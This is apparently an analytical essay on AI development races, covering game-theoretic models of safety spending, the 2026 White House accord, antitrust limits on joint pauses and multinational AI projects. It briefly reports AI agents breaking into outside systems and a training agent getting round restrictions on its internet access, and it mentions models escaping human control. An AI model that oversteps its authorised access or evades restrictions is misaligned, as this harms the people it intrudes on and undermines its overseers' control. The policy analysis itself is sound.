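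For the same reason, Gan is sceptical of the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies made voluntary safety commitments but accepted no limit on speed. Audits could still help by making the companies spend more on safety. In the model, raising every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The probability stays this high largely because the laboratories respond by moving three-quarters of their computing power into capability research, leaving none for customers. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety spending lowers the probability to 4%.

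Gan's model does not measure how well audits work, so the accord might do better than it predicts if auditors caught problems that extra safety research would miss. The prediction that the accord leaves the incentive to hurry in place is more reliable, because the accord does not make arriving first less valuable.

### How far to trust these numbers

Gan calls the figures illustrative, and some of the results are sensitive to them. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. At 75%, the contest for the prize accounts for about two-thirds of the gap, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the causes. At 25%, it accounts for less than half, and the larger cause is that each laboratory ignores most of the danger it adds for others.

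In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are only 5% to 10%, though these are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff. If the risk is below about 12%, no positive value of κ makes three laboratories choose to use half their computing power for capability research, because they would use more than half even without a prize for leading. The fitted model also breaks down if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The percentages in the table are therefore unreliable if the risk is low or takeoff is very fast.

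The results also depend on how quickly safety researchers learn. If they learned nothing new over time, waiting would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the laboratories down. Gan holds each laboratory's rate of research spending constant, so none can respond when a rival suddenly takes the lead.

For national programmes, the model's most important assumption is that each new laboratory enters at the frontier, with the same technology and as much computing power as the others. No national programme has yet produced a developer like that.

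### Other models of competition

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. In its model, teams copy strategies that have worked well for others rather than calculating the best move. A team that skips safety works faster but may lose everything in a setback. In a short race for one large prize, there is a range of risk in which unsafe behaviour spreads even though the teams would be better off if all were safe.

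That range starts at a risk of 33% if skipping safety makes a team one and a half times as fast. Its upper end depends on the number of teams, n:

1 − 1/(n × Hₙ × 1.5)

where Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. This gives 78% for two teams, 88% for three and 94% for five. With more teams, there is a greater chance that at least one skips safety and wins. As in the other models, the first few additions matter most.

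In a long race without a decisive finish, by contrast, teams earn most of their money along the way, and safe behaviour becomes common. Han and colleagues even find that when the risk of disaster is low, teams can be too cautious for the common good, and that this happens more often when there are more teams. The danger of extra competitors therefore depends partly on whether the AI race has a decisive finish. An advocate who expects steady progress and no lasting victory has less reason to worry about extra competitors, but also less reason to fear that China will win permanently.

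Models in which all teams compete on equal terms may exaggerate the effect of a small newcomer. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates races in which some developers have far more connections to competitors than others. This made unsafe behaviour much less common, whereas spreading competitors evenly over a grid hardly changed it. The real industry is also uneven, since a few American companies compete almost everywhere and many national developers mainly serve their home markets. The comparison is loose, because the simulations had at least 100 developers and frontier AI has only a handful of companies.

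Gan assumes that the newcomer brings its own computing power. According to Gan's summary, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the competitors and finds that more of the pool goes to speed as their number grows. A fixed pool may better describe the position of national programmes while advanced chips are scarce. If a government buys chips that an existing developer would have bought, the industry's total computing power stays the same and more of it may go into racing.

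Competition among the companies that use AI can have the opposite effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells to competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice. An agency that prevents such mistakes lowers its costs and wins business from its rivals. Competition therefore generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits.

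The provider may still spend too little on safety, because its fees do not capture all the value that customers get from safer AI. A legal minimum for safety raises spending in Tsoy's model, but a very strict one reduces profits and could drive the provider out of the market. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, and its main version has only one provider. It supports the hope that competing banks or hospitals will be careful about the AI they use, but gives no reason to expect that another frontier developer would make the existing ones more careful.

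### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Most of the others timed out or failed a comprehension test.

Participants played in pairs, each representing a technology company. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

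Players who chose unsafe development risked losing everything, but only if they won or tied. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they chose it, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who always did. In the 90% group, two players who were always safe could expect about 59 points each, compared with about 7 each for two who were always unsafe.

Participants still chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both the 60% and the 90% group, and 64% of the time in the 10% group. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that the 90% group would be safer than the 60% group and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and it had a much larger proportion of South Africans than the 60% group, so its higher figure may partly reflect the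 different mix of participants.

The clearest pattern was that people copied their opponents. When a participant had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made an unsafe choice. The study looked for this pattern only after its predictions had failed, but the pattern held in both of its fullest analyses.

The effect in the study's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one analysis. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The effect was not significant in a similar analysis that left out the participant's first choice (p = 0.113), or in the type of analysis planned in advance (p = 0.064). After a player had chosen unsafe development and the opponent had not, the effect was in the opposite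 direction, and players were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

The experiment also had only two competitors in each race, so it cannot show what effect a third would have. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. The experiment's most useful lesson for a larger field is that one careless developer may make others careless. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that larger groups are more likely to include a careless developer.

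### What a state-backed follower changes

A follower that stays well behind should have little effect on the leaders' choices. In the Armstrong model it has none, because only the top two competitors matter. Gan's formulas can also include a follower, although Gan does not use them this way. If three leaders are level and a follower arrives a year later, the follower has a 12% chance of the prize and each leader has 29%. With a fixed hazard per laboratory, adding the follower only slightly lowers the cut in hazard that a leader demands for a month of delay, from 8.25% to 8.20%.

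It is less clear whether the follower itself takes more risk. On the same figures, gaining a month is worth less to a follower than to a leader, because the follower would probably lose anyway. The experiment offers some evidence of the opposite, that people who fall behind gamble more, but its rules may explain the difference. Trailing players risked almost nothing by being unsafe, since a setback could hurt them only if they caught up. A company that can sell an inferior model or rely on steady public funding has something to lose even if it never catches up.

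The terms of public funding affect safety. In Gan's formula, the larger B is, a laboratory's value without the prize, the smaller the benefit needed to justify a month's delay. A government that pays a developer to serve hospitals in the national language raises B. If it instead threatens to end funding unless the developer tops a ranking, the developer becomes more like a trailing player with nothing to lose.

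A follower can also cause harm without influencing the leaders. Within a year or two it may reach today's frontier capability. By then, researchers will know more about the dangers at that level, and defenders will have had time to prepare. But a smaller developer may have less money for safety, and if it publishes its model's weights, anybody can remove the safeguards. The model then adds another chance of disaster unless the leaders' systems can protect against it.

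Leading developers may also react to what they expect a rival to become. If a government announces a huge cluster and promises to catch up, leading developers could start to hurry before the government has trained a model. Followers can also weaken regulation, as Mistral may have done in France. Looser rules apply to every developer in the market, so a follower can increase the risk from companies far ahead of it.

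The racing problem would be worst if a national programme succeeded. A developer that caught up would narrow the leader's margin in the Armstrong model and become another full competitor in Gan's model. It could also provide the benefits that followers mostly cannot, such as finding hidden loyalties in other companies' models. Advocates therefore cannot both dismiss the racing problem on the grounds that national developers are far behind and justify the programmes by what those developers could do at the frontier.

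## Safety coordination among rival developers

The fifth premise of the case for national programmes is that developers can still coordinate on safety when there are more of them. The record of 2025 and 2026 supports this for agreements that don't limit how fast companies develop AI, but it offers little evidence that rivals will agree to slow down.

### Four kinds of agreement

Developers can agree to report incidents to each other, use common tests, follow joint standards or limit their pace. The table lists these from easiest to hardest.

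| Agreement | What each developer gives up | What its rivals cannot easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Secrecy about failures and near-misses | Whether it is hiding an incident |
| Common tests | Some control over how others judge its models | Whether it submitted its most capable model |
| Joint standards | The freedom to set its own safety requirements | Whether its staff follow the standard |
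| Pace | Revenue, and possibly its lead | Whether it is training a stronger model in secret |

Sharing incident reports is the least demanding form of coordination, since a company that describes a failure can still sell whatever it likes. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an information-sharing agreement. The forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of them American. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very few details about the agreement are public, so outsiders can hardly judge how well it works.

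Common tests require developers to give others access to their models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's models. Felstead sees the exercise's restriction to publicly available models as a weakness. Companies may accept outside tests more readily if their rivals face them too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed President Trump's order on the review of frontier models in early June 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

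Joint standards are harder to agree on because they require companies to act on test results. Two companies can use the same test for biological risks and still disagree about which score should stop a release. An agreement to limit the pace of development is harder still, because it costs every company revenue and a company that breaks it can overtake those that keep it.

All four become more difficult with more parties. Two developers form one pair that must watch each other, while six form 15. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 81% with two developers and 53% with six. One defector does limited damage to an agreement on incident reports, because the others still learn from each other, but one defector from an agreement on pace can give all the others a reason to speed up again.

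Coordination also becomes harder as more governments get involved, because their aims differ and can change after an election. In autumn 2024 the United States announced an international network of government AI safety institutes. By mid-2025 Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States had turned its institute into CAISI, whose new tasks included guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Kraus also notes that the G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". Several institutes kept testing for AI threats together even as political support for this work weakened.

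### When two firms can slow down

AI companies might slow development without a government telling them to, if a disaster would cost them enough. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two firms that care only about profit would do this.

1. Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress, and development itself costs nothing.
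2. Safety research and institutions can handle AI up to a certain level of capability. That level rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed and which the firms cannot influence.
3. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the safe level. If either goes above it, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good.
4. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. It discounts future profits at rate r.
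5. Each firm can see the other's capability at all times.

If both firms start at the safe level, they can "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety does. Their profits then grow at the rate g(α − β). If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. Let λ be the hazard, or the rate at which disaster strikes, and suppose for simplicity that it is constant above the safe level. For each unit of current profit, a firm's future is worth

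pacing together: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing together: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

A second threshold applies to a leading firm whose rival will race whatever the leader does. If the leader slows from full speed to g, it loses profit growth of (1 − g)α, so the leader gains from slowing only if the hazard rate λ is greater than (1 − g)α. If the hazard rises with the distance above the safe level, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

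The two thresholds create three cases. The example uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Hazard | In the example | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the thresholds | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, while a permanent race breaks down |

In the middle case, both firms can want to slow down and still race. With a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing together is worth 0.40 to each firm, 16% more than the 0.345 from racing together. But Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340. Each firm therefore does whatever it expects the other to do.

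A promise without a penalty can help in this middle case by changing what each firm expects. The firms can back it by threatening to race forever if either breaks it. Below the lower threshold, promises are useless because each firm earns more by racing even if the other keeps its word.

Pacing becomes easier to sustain as safety progresses faster, as the risk of disaster rises, and as firms care more about the distant future. With a constant hazard of 0.9, for example, raising the rate of safety progress, g, from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the thresholds to 0.25 and 0.5, and the permanent race is no longer self-sustaining. Safety research therefore makes restraint easier as well as protecting people directly. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with the distance above the safe level, racing can remain self-sustaining even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

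The firms consider only their own lost profits, so they may race at a level of danger that the public would find intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms took wider social losses into account. A government could achieve this by making developers pay for the harm they cause.

Whether the leading developer pauses also depends on how far capability already exceeds the safe level. If the gap is large, a pause means a long wait while existing models remain dangerous, so the leader prefers to keep racing. If the gap is smaller, the leader may pause, but its rival keeps developing at full speed until it catches up. A national programme that is behind would welcome this, but an American developer in front would have to give up its lead, which many supporters of Western AI want to preserve.

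Cooperation that suits the firms may also fail to protect the public. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for some parameter values, both firms earn more by taking turns to develop beyond the safe level than by pacing.

### Secret progress

Real developers cannot always see each other's capabilities, because they use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it. A firm can then speed up in secret, and its rival finds out only when the firm releases the first model it developed at the faster pace.

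In the example above, with a constant hazard of 0.9, breaking the agreement is worth

(1 − e^(−2.4L)) / 2.4 + e^(−2.4L) / 2.9

If the rival responds with no lag, cheating returns 0.345, less than the 0.40 from pacing. With a very long lag, the return from cheating approaches 0.417, which is more than pacing returns. The two are equal at a lag of about 0.61 of the model's time units. At that lag, the cheat's profits would be about 84% higher than under pacing by the time the rival's response reached the market. The time units do not correspond to months, so the calculation cannot show how long a real lag could safely be.

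Secrecy determines whether pacing holds only when the hazard is in a middle range, because a high enough hazard sustains pacing at any lag and a low enough one rules it out even at the shortest. Agreements between companies are most useful in that range. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company and follow its unreleased models. They give the example of METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models.

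An embedded evaluator shortens the lag only if rivals learn what it finds. An evaluator that reports only to the company's board may improve that company's safety, but it gives competitors no reason to trust the company. More developers would mean more companies for evaluators to watch, and a government that had paid for a national developer as a strategic asset might refuse to admit foreign evaluators.

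### What developers promised and did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more dangerous. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

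A firm in the middle case behaves this way if it expects its rivals to race. The policy also makes Anthropic's caution depend on how many strong competitors it has, because each newcomer near the frontier makes Anthropic less likely to have a significant lead. The policy is the most direct evidence from 2026 that extra competitors can weaken a developer's commitment to safety.

In July, 1,386 people who worked at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. The signatories asked for the means to slow down, which commits their employers to much less than a slowdown would.

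OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work after that summer's incidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for good answers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

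OpenAI stopped work again in September, after an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

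These pauses cost money, so they are better evidence of restraint than a statement of principles. But each company was reacting to its own failures, and none of the pauses made competitors wait. The industry soon regained its pace, with a run of flagship releases in November.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a more ambitious plan with three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Fudenberg and Koh record that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk also voiced support.

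Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary because Meta had delayed a model on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. A company can hold back a product it considers unsafe, but it loses much more by slowing down for long while rivals race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader gains from slowing alone only if the hazard is above the upper threshold.

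Altman matched the step that gives competitors more information, which could make a later agreement on the pace of development easier to keep. No developer has publicly accepted a shared limit on that pace.

### The White House accord

The broadest agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Its six signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The one-page text contains four layers of checks, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

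- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking into systems by accident.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole system and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

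The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. The text allows that governments may later turn its measures into laws or regulations.

The accord covers the second and third kinds of agreement only loosely. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or single testing method. Six auditors could therefore apply six different tests, which would make the companies' results hard to compare. Gan adds that the companies do not have to publish the results. The audits may catch problems inside each company, but they give rivals little of the knowledge about one another that an agreement on pace would need.

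All six signatories are American. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and AMD's Lisa Su attended the meeting without signing. Mistral, Cohere, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are also outside the accord. Their absence matters little if the frontier is defined most strictly, since Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all signed. It would matter more if a national programme produced a real competitor, because the accord has no way to bring in a company that answers to another government.

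Implementation had barely begun by December. Officials met the six companies on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
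| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a first compliance review by an independent board committee |

Nine weeks after the signing, the accord had produced a timetable. The January date for the boards is only a goal, but the timetable makes the promises easier to check, because anyone can ask in February whether a company has an auditor.

### Is there a race to the top?

In a race to the top, developers gain by being safer than their rivals, or by appearing to be. Altman's response to Amodei is the best example from 2026, because one company made a commitment and its closest competitor matched it within days. Zuckerberg's reply partly fits too. He defended Meta by citing a delay for safety, so he evidently thought caution would improve its reputation.

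The evidence is weaker for safety measures that require large sacrifices. Because of its competitors, Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause, and the summer's pauses followed embarrassing failures that each company would have had reason to fix anyway. Customers find safety hard to judge, so companies will tend to match each other's easy measures and avoid the demanding ones.

Voluntary commitments can also lapse when interest fades. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, leading AI companies promised to reduce the risks AI posed to elections, and many of them published progress reports. The pledge expired at the end of that year, and Kraus notes that there was no effort to replace it at the 2025 conference. The White House accord's commitments have no end date, but they also depend on companies and politicians staying interested.

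Vague promises last longer because they rarely require developers to do anything. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead observes that the charter does not define which projects would qualify or what "close" means.

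### Where cooperation meets competition law

Companies that cooperate on safety also have to comply with competition law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, as illegal "per se", which means that good intentions are no defence. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

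Felstead applies these rules to AI safety. He draws partly on a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for developers to pause together when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The table summarises his conclusions.

| What developers do | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Test each other's models or share incident reports | Probably lawful under the rule of reason |
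| Exchange release dates or pricing plans | Risky, because this can help them collude |
| Pause independently, without any agreement | Little risk |
| Sign a contract to pause together | High risk of being illegal per se |
| Each promise a shared auditor to pause if any model fails | Uncertain, with some argument for the rule of reason |
| Agree on a minimum price for safer models | Probably illegal per se, even if the money pays for safety |
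| Pause because the law requires it | No violation |

Shared standards leave companies freer to compete than price agreements do. Two developers that use the same test for cyber risks can still compete on price, quality and release dates, and their customers get better information. If they agreed on a price instead, customers would pay more and get nothing in return. A joint pause is harder to classify, because its purpose may be safety but it works by keeping products off the market.

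A 1984 Supreme Court case about televised college football is a precedent for treating some restrictions more leniently. The Court accepted that some industries cannot offer their product at all unless competitors agree on rules. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the size of the field. Felstead thinks developers could make a similar argument for a pause if an independent auditor applied objective tests. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can sell a model without its rivals' cooperation.

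European law has the same tension. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit production or technical development. It exempts agreements that bring technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. Joint safety research could qualify fairly easily, but a joint pause would be a much harder case because it directly limits technical development.

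A cartel of carmakers shows why regulators are suspicious of technical cooperation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. Their engineers had met to discuss technology, and the resulting cars may have been dirtier than they would have been under competition. AI companies could likewise use a joint standard to agree to do too little about safety.

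Felstead believes that most safety cooperation would survive a legal challenge, but that developers' uncertainty about the outcome is enough to discourage it. The federal government, state attorneys-general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs who win can normally recover three times their losses. He proposes several remedies.

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which already guarantees the rule of reason for joint research but excludes restrictions on output. A narrow exception could allow pauses that respond to a specific danger and are transparent, temporary and open to review.
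- It could exempt the sharing of information about frontier risks, as it did for cyber threats in 2015.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add a safe harbour for AI safety.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department in advance how it would respond to a particular plan.

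New guidelines would be the quickest of these options, but they would not stop private lawsuits, and a later administration could change them. The exemption for sharing information seems the safest first step, because it would help with incident reports and tests without letting companies restrict supply. An exception for pauses would be more valuable if the danger is great, but also easier to abuse. Critics such as the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. A pause designed by those companies could do this by stopping a newcomer just before it caught up.

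The White House accord poses a milder version of the problem. Gan cites a law firm's warning that the signatories' regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, even though their commitments do not restrict prices or development speed.

### Rules for everyone in a market

Voluntary safety agreements can break competition law, and a careful company may worry that its rivals will ignore them. A legal duty avoids both problems. Binding all companies matters a lot in Gan's model, where restraint by one of three laboratories achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

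The EU's AI Act is the main example of binding safety rules for general-purpose models. Developers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model or remove it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

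The Act therefore makes the first three kinds of agreement at least partly compulsory in one large market. It applies to American, Chinese and European developers if they offer their models there, so it covers companies that the White House accord leaves out. Its heaviest duties mostly do not apply to small national developers. South Korea's A.X K1, for instance, falls well below the threshold for systemic risk.

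The law does much less to limit the pace of development. A developer can train models as fast as it likes if it meets the safety duties. The Act applies mainly to models placed on the European market, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months or launch it everywhere except Europe. Removing a model from the market would be an extreme step, because the Commission would have to be willing to use its powers against American companies when Washington objects to European technology rules. A fine is a more believable threat, because European regulators have imposed large ones before.

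Regulators also have to set a common rule at the right level. A weak standard would let every developer comply while the danger grows, and one that only the richest companies can afford would reduce the number of competitors. Voluntary agreements are easier to correct, and they let companies try out methods before legislators write them into law. The accord's auditors could help with this if they publish enough for governments to learn from their work.

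### Coordination between Washington and Beijing

European law can bind Chinese developers only when they offer models in Europe, and American law has similar limits. Including China in an agreement on the pace of AI development would require the Chinese government's consent. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, though states care about security as well as profit.

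The United States and China have started with the easiest kind of agreement. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. An incident channel could be useful even between hostile states. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese network, the US government could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack.

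Earlier talks produced one notable result, an agreement between Joe Biden and Xi to limit the use of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons. Their officials also held talks on AI in Geneva. Kraus lists both among the Biden administration's efforts that faded or lost priority in 2025. The new dialogue could fade too, since neither side has accepted obligations that would outlast a change of policy.

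A limit on the pace of development would be far harder to agree. Each government would need to know what the other's laboratories were training, but neither is likely to admit the other's evaluators to its most secret projects. In the model's terms, the lag before either side discovered a breach could be very long. Monitoring chips and electricity use might shorten it, because large training runs are hard to hide completely, but inspectors would still struggle to tell what the computers were doing.

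More Western developers would complicate safety talks between Washington and Beijing if the new developers were outside the United States. Washington can promise to restrain companies in California, and it has shown that it can halt a company's sales of a model within hours. It could not make the same promise for a frontier developer in Seoul or Paris. South Korea or France would have to join the agreement too, and Beijing would have one more government to trust.

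## One joint project, many projects or guaranteed access

Separate national developers are one answer to dependence on a few American and Chinese companies. Governments could also support a single Western project, build a frontier laboratory jointly with other middle powers, negotiate access to foreign models, or use laws and purchasing to influence the leading companies. The options differ in how many organisations would train frontier models, how concentrated power would be, how easily a foreign government could cut off a country's access, how easily developers could coordinate on safety, and how much governments would pay.

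### A single Western project

If the US government merged the country's leading AI developers, or closed all but one, Western companies could no longer race each other. In its note on a single Western project, first published in December 2024, Forethought found the overall effect very unclear and warned against being confident about the benefits. It tentatively guessed that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power.

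A single joint project might reduce racing within the West by less than it first appears, because teams inside it could still compete and the realistic alternative may be several well-regulated companies rather than an unrestrained race. Its effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling American computing power could lengthen the US lead and leave more time for caution, but China might centralise too, or try to delay the Americans, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could also slow the project.

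A single project would have fewer systems to defend against theft and could get the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so it might face more serious attacks, and sooner. Forethought expects centralisation to protect better against ordinary thieves than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have even more reason to if there were only one.

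Forethought's deciding concern is the concentration of power. The government could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, and could forbid it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But a government could reverse these policies, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive. Forethought had seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

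Readers who favour centralisation replied that each additional project adds another chance of disaster, and that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. The security point is persuasive if one stolen model is enough to spread a dangerous capability. Readers also objected that the conclusion depends on Forethought's estimate that the risk from AI escaping human control is under 10%. If that risk is much higher, it matters less which humans would have held power.

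Some readers expected a single project to slow progress. One compared it to nuclear fusion, saying that research stagnated because governments concentrated their money on one reactor design. Another thought fusion was slow because it is hard. A slower project would give safety researchers more time but shorten the lead over China, so supporters of centralisation can't count on both the extra time and the longer lead.

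Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects, and it suggests two compromises. A central project could do only pre-training and safety testing, then share models close to the best with several companies that adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several developers could keep building models, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one. The approval rule would preserve competition while giving the government a way to slow all the developers down at once.

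A single American project would be the most dangerous supplier for a country outside the United States to depend on, because no other American company could replace it. Allies could ask for a share of control, but they have little to offer that Washington lacks, apart from their positions in the chip supply chain.

### A joint project of middle powers

Middle powers could instead pool their own resources. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a partnership could reach the frontier, while separate national champions would stay behind it and duplicate each other's spending. The economic argument is sound because training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries can split one training bill and each pay for its own use.

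The partners would start far behind the United States in computing capacity. Abecassis and colleagues put American capacity in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that of the other six G7 countries combined at 79,000, about 7% as much. They are more optimistic about talent, because 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have already left for American companies, so it measures how many a partnership could try to recruit.

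The blueprint cites CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. CERN shows that governments can share the cost of machines that few would build alone, but it does not have to compete with commercial rivals. Airbus is a closer comparison because European governments backed it against established American manufacturers. But an airliner, like Galileo, keeps its value far longer than a frontier model.

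The proposals differ widely in cost. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. Buying a new leading cluster every year from 2025 to 2028 would cost about $40 billion. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates a cost of $500 billion over four years.

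Most of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. Leicht wants the project to have about as much computing power as one major American laboratory currently plans to add. That means roughly 3 million advanced chips, more than five times as many as Colossus 2, and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, at a cost of $275 billion to $300 billion. The project would need the chips for experiments, post-training and running its own coding agents, as well as for the final training run. Qian estimates that little of the leaders' computing power goes to pre-training, which supports including these other uses. Leicht admits that his figures could be far off, but he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

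His plan structures the laboratory as a private company owned mainly by governments. Governments would carry the early risk, as they did with Airbus, and could sell shares if the laboratory succeeded. About $25 billion would buy roughly half of the coalition's existing AI industry, including teams from firms such as Mistral and Cohere. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the laboratory and keep ministries from interfering in research.

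The hardest part may be keeping the coalition together. Leicht would like Britain, Japan and South Korea to join, but he expects them to prefer their own arrangements with Washington. That leaves the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely founders. The United States could offer any of them data centres or an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht therefore wants members to commit most of their money at the start, with no way to withdraw it.

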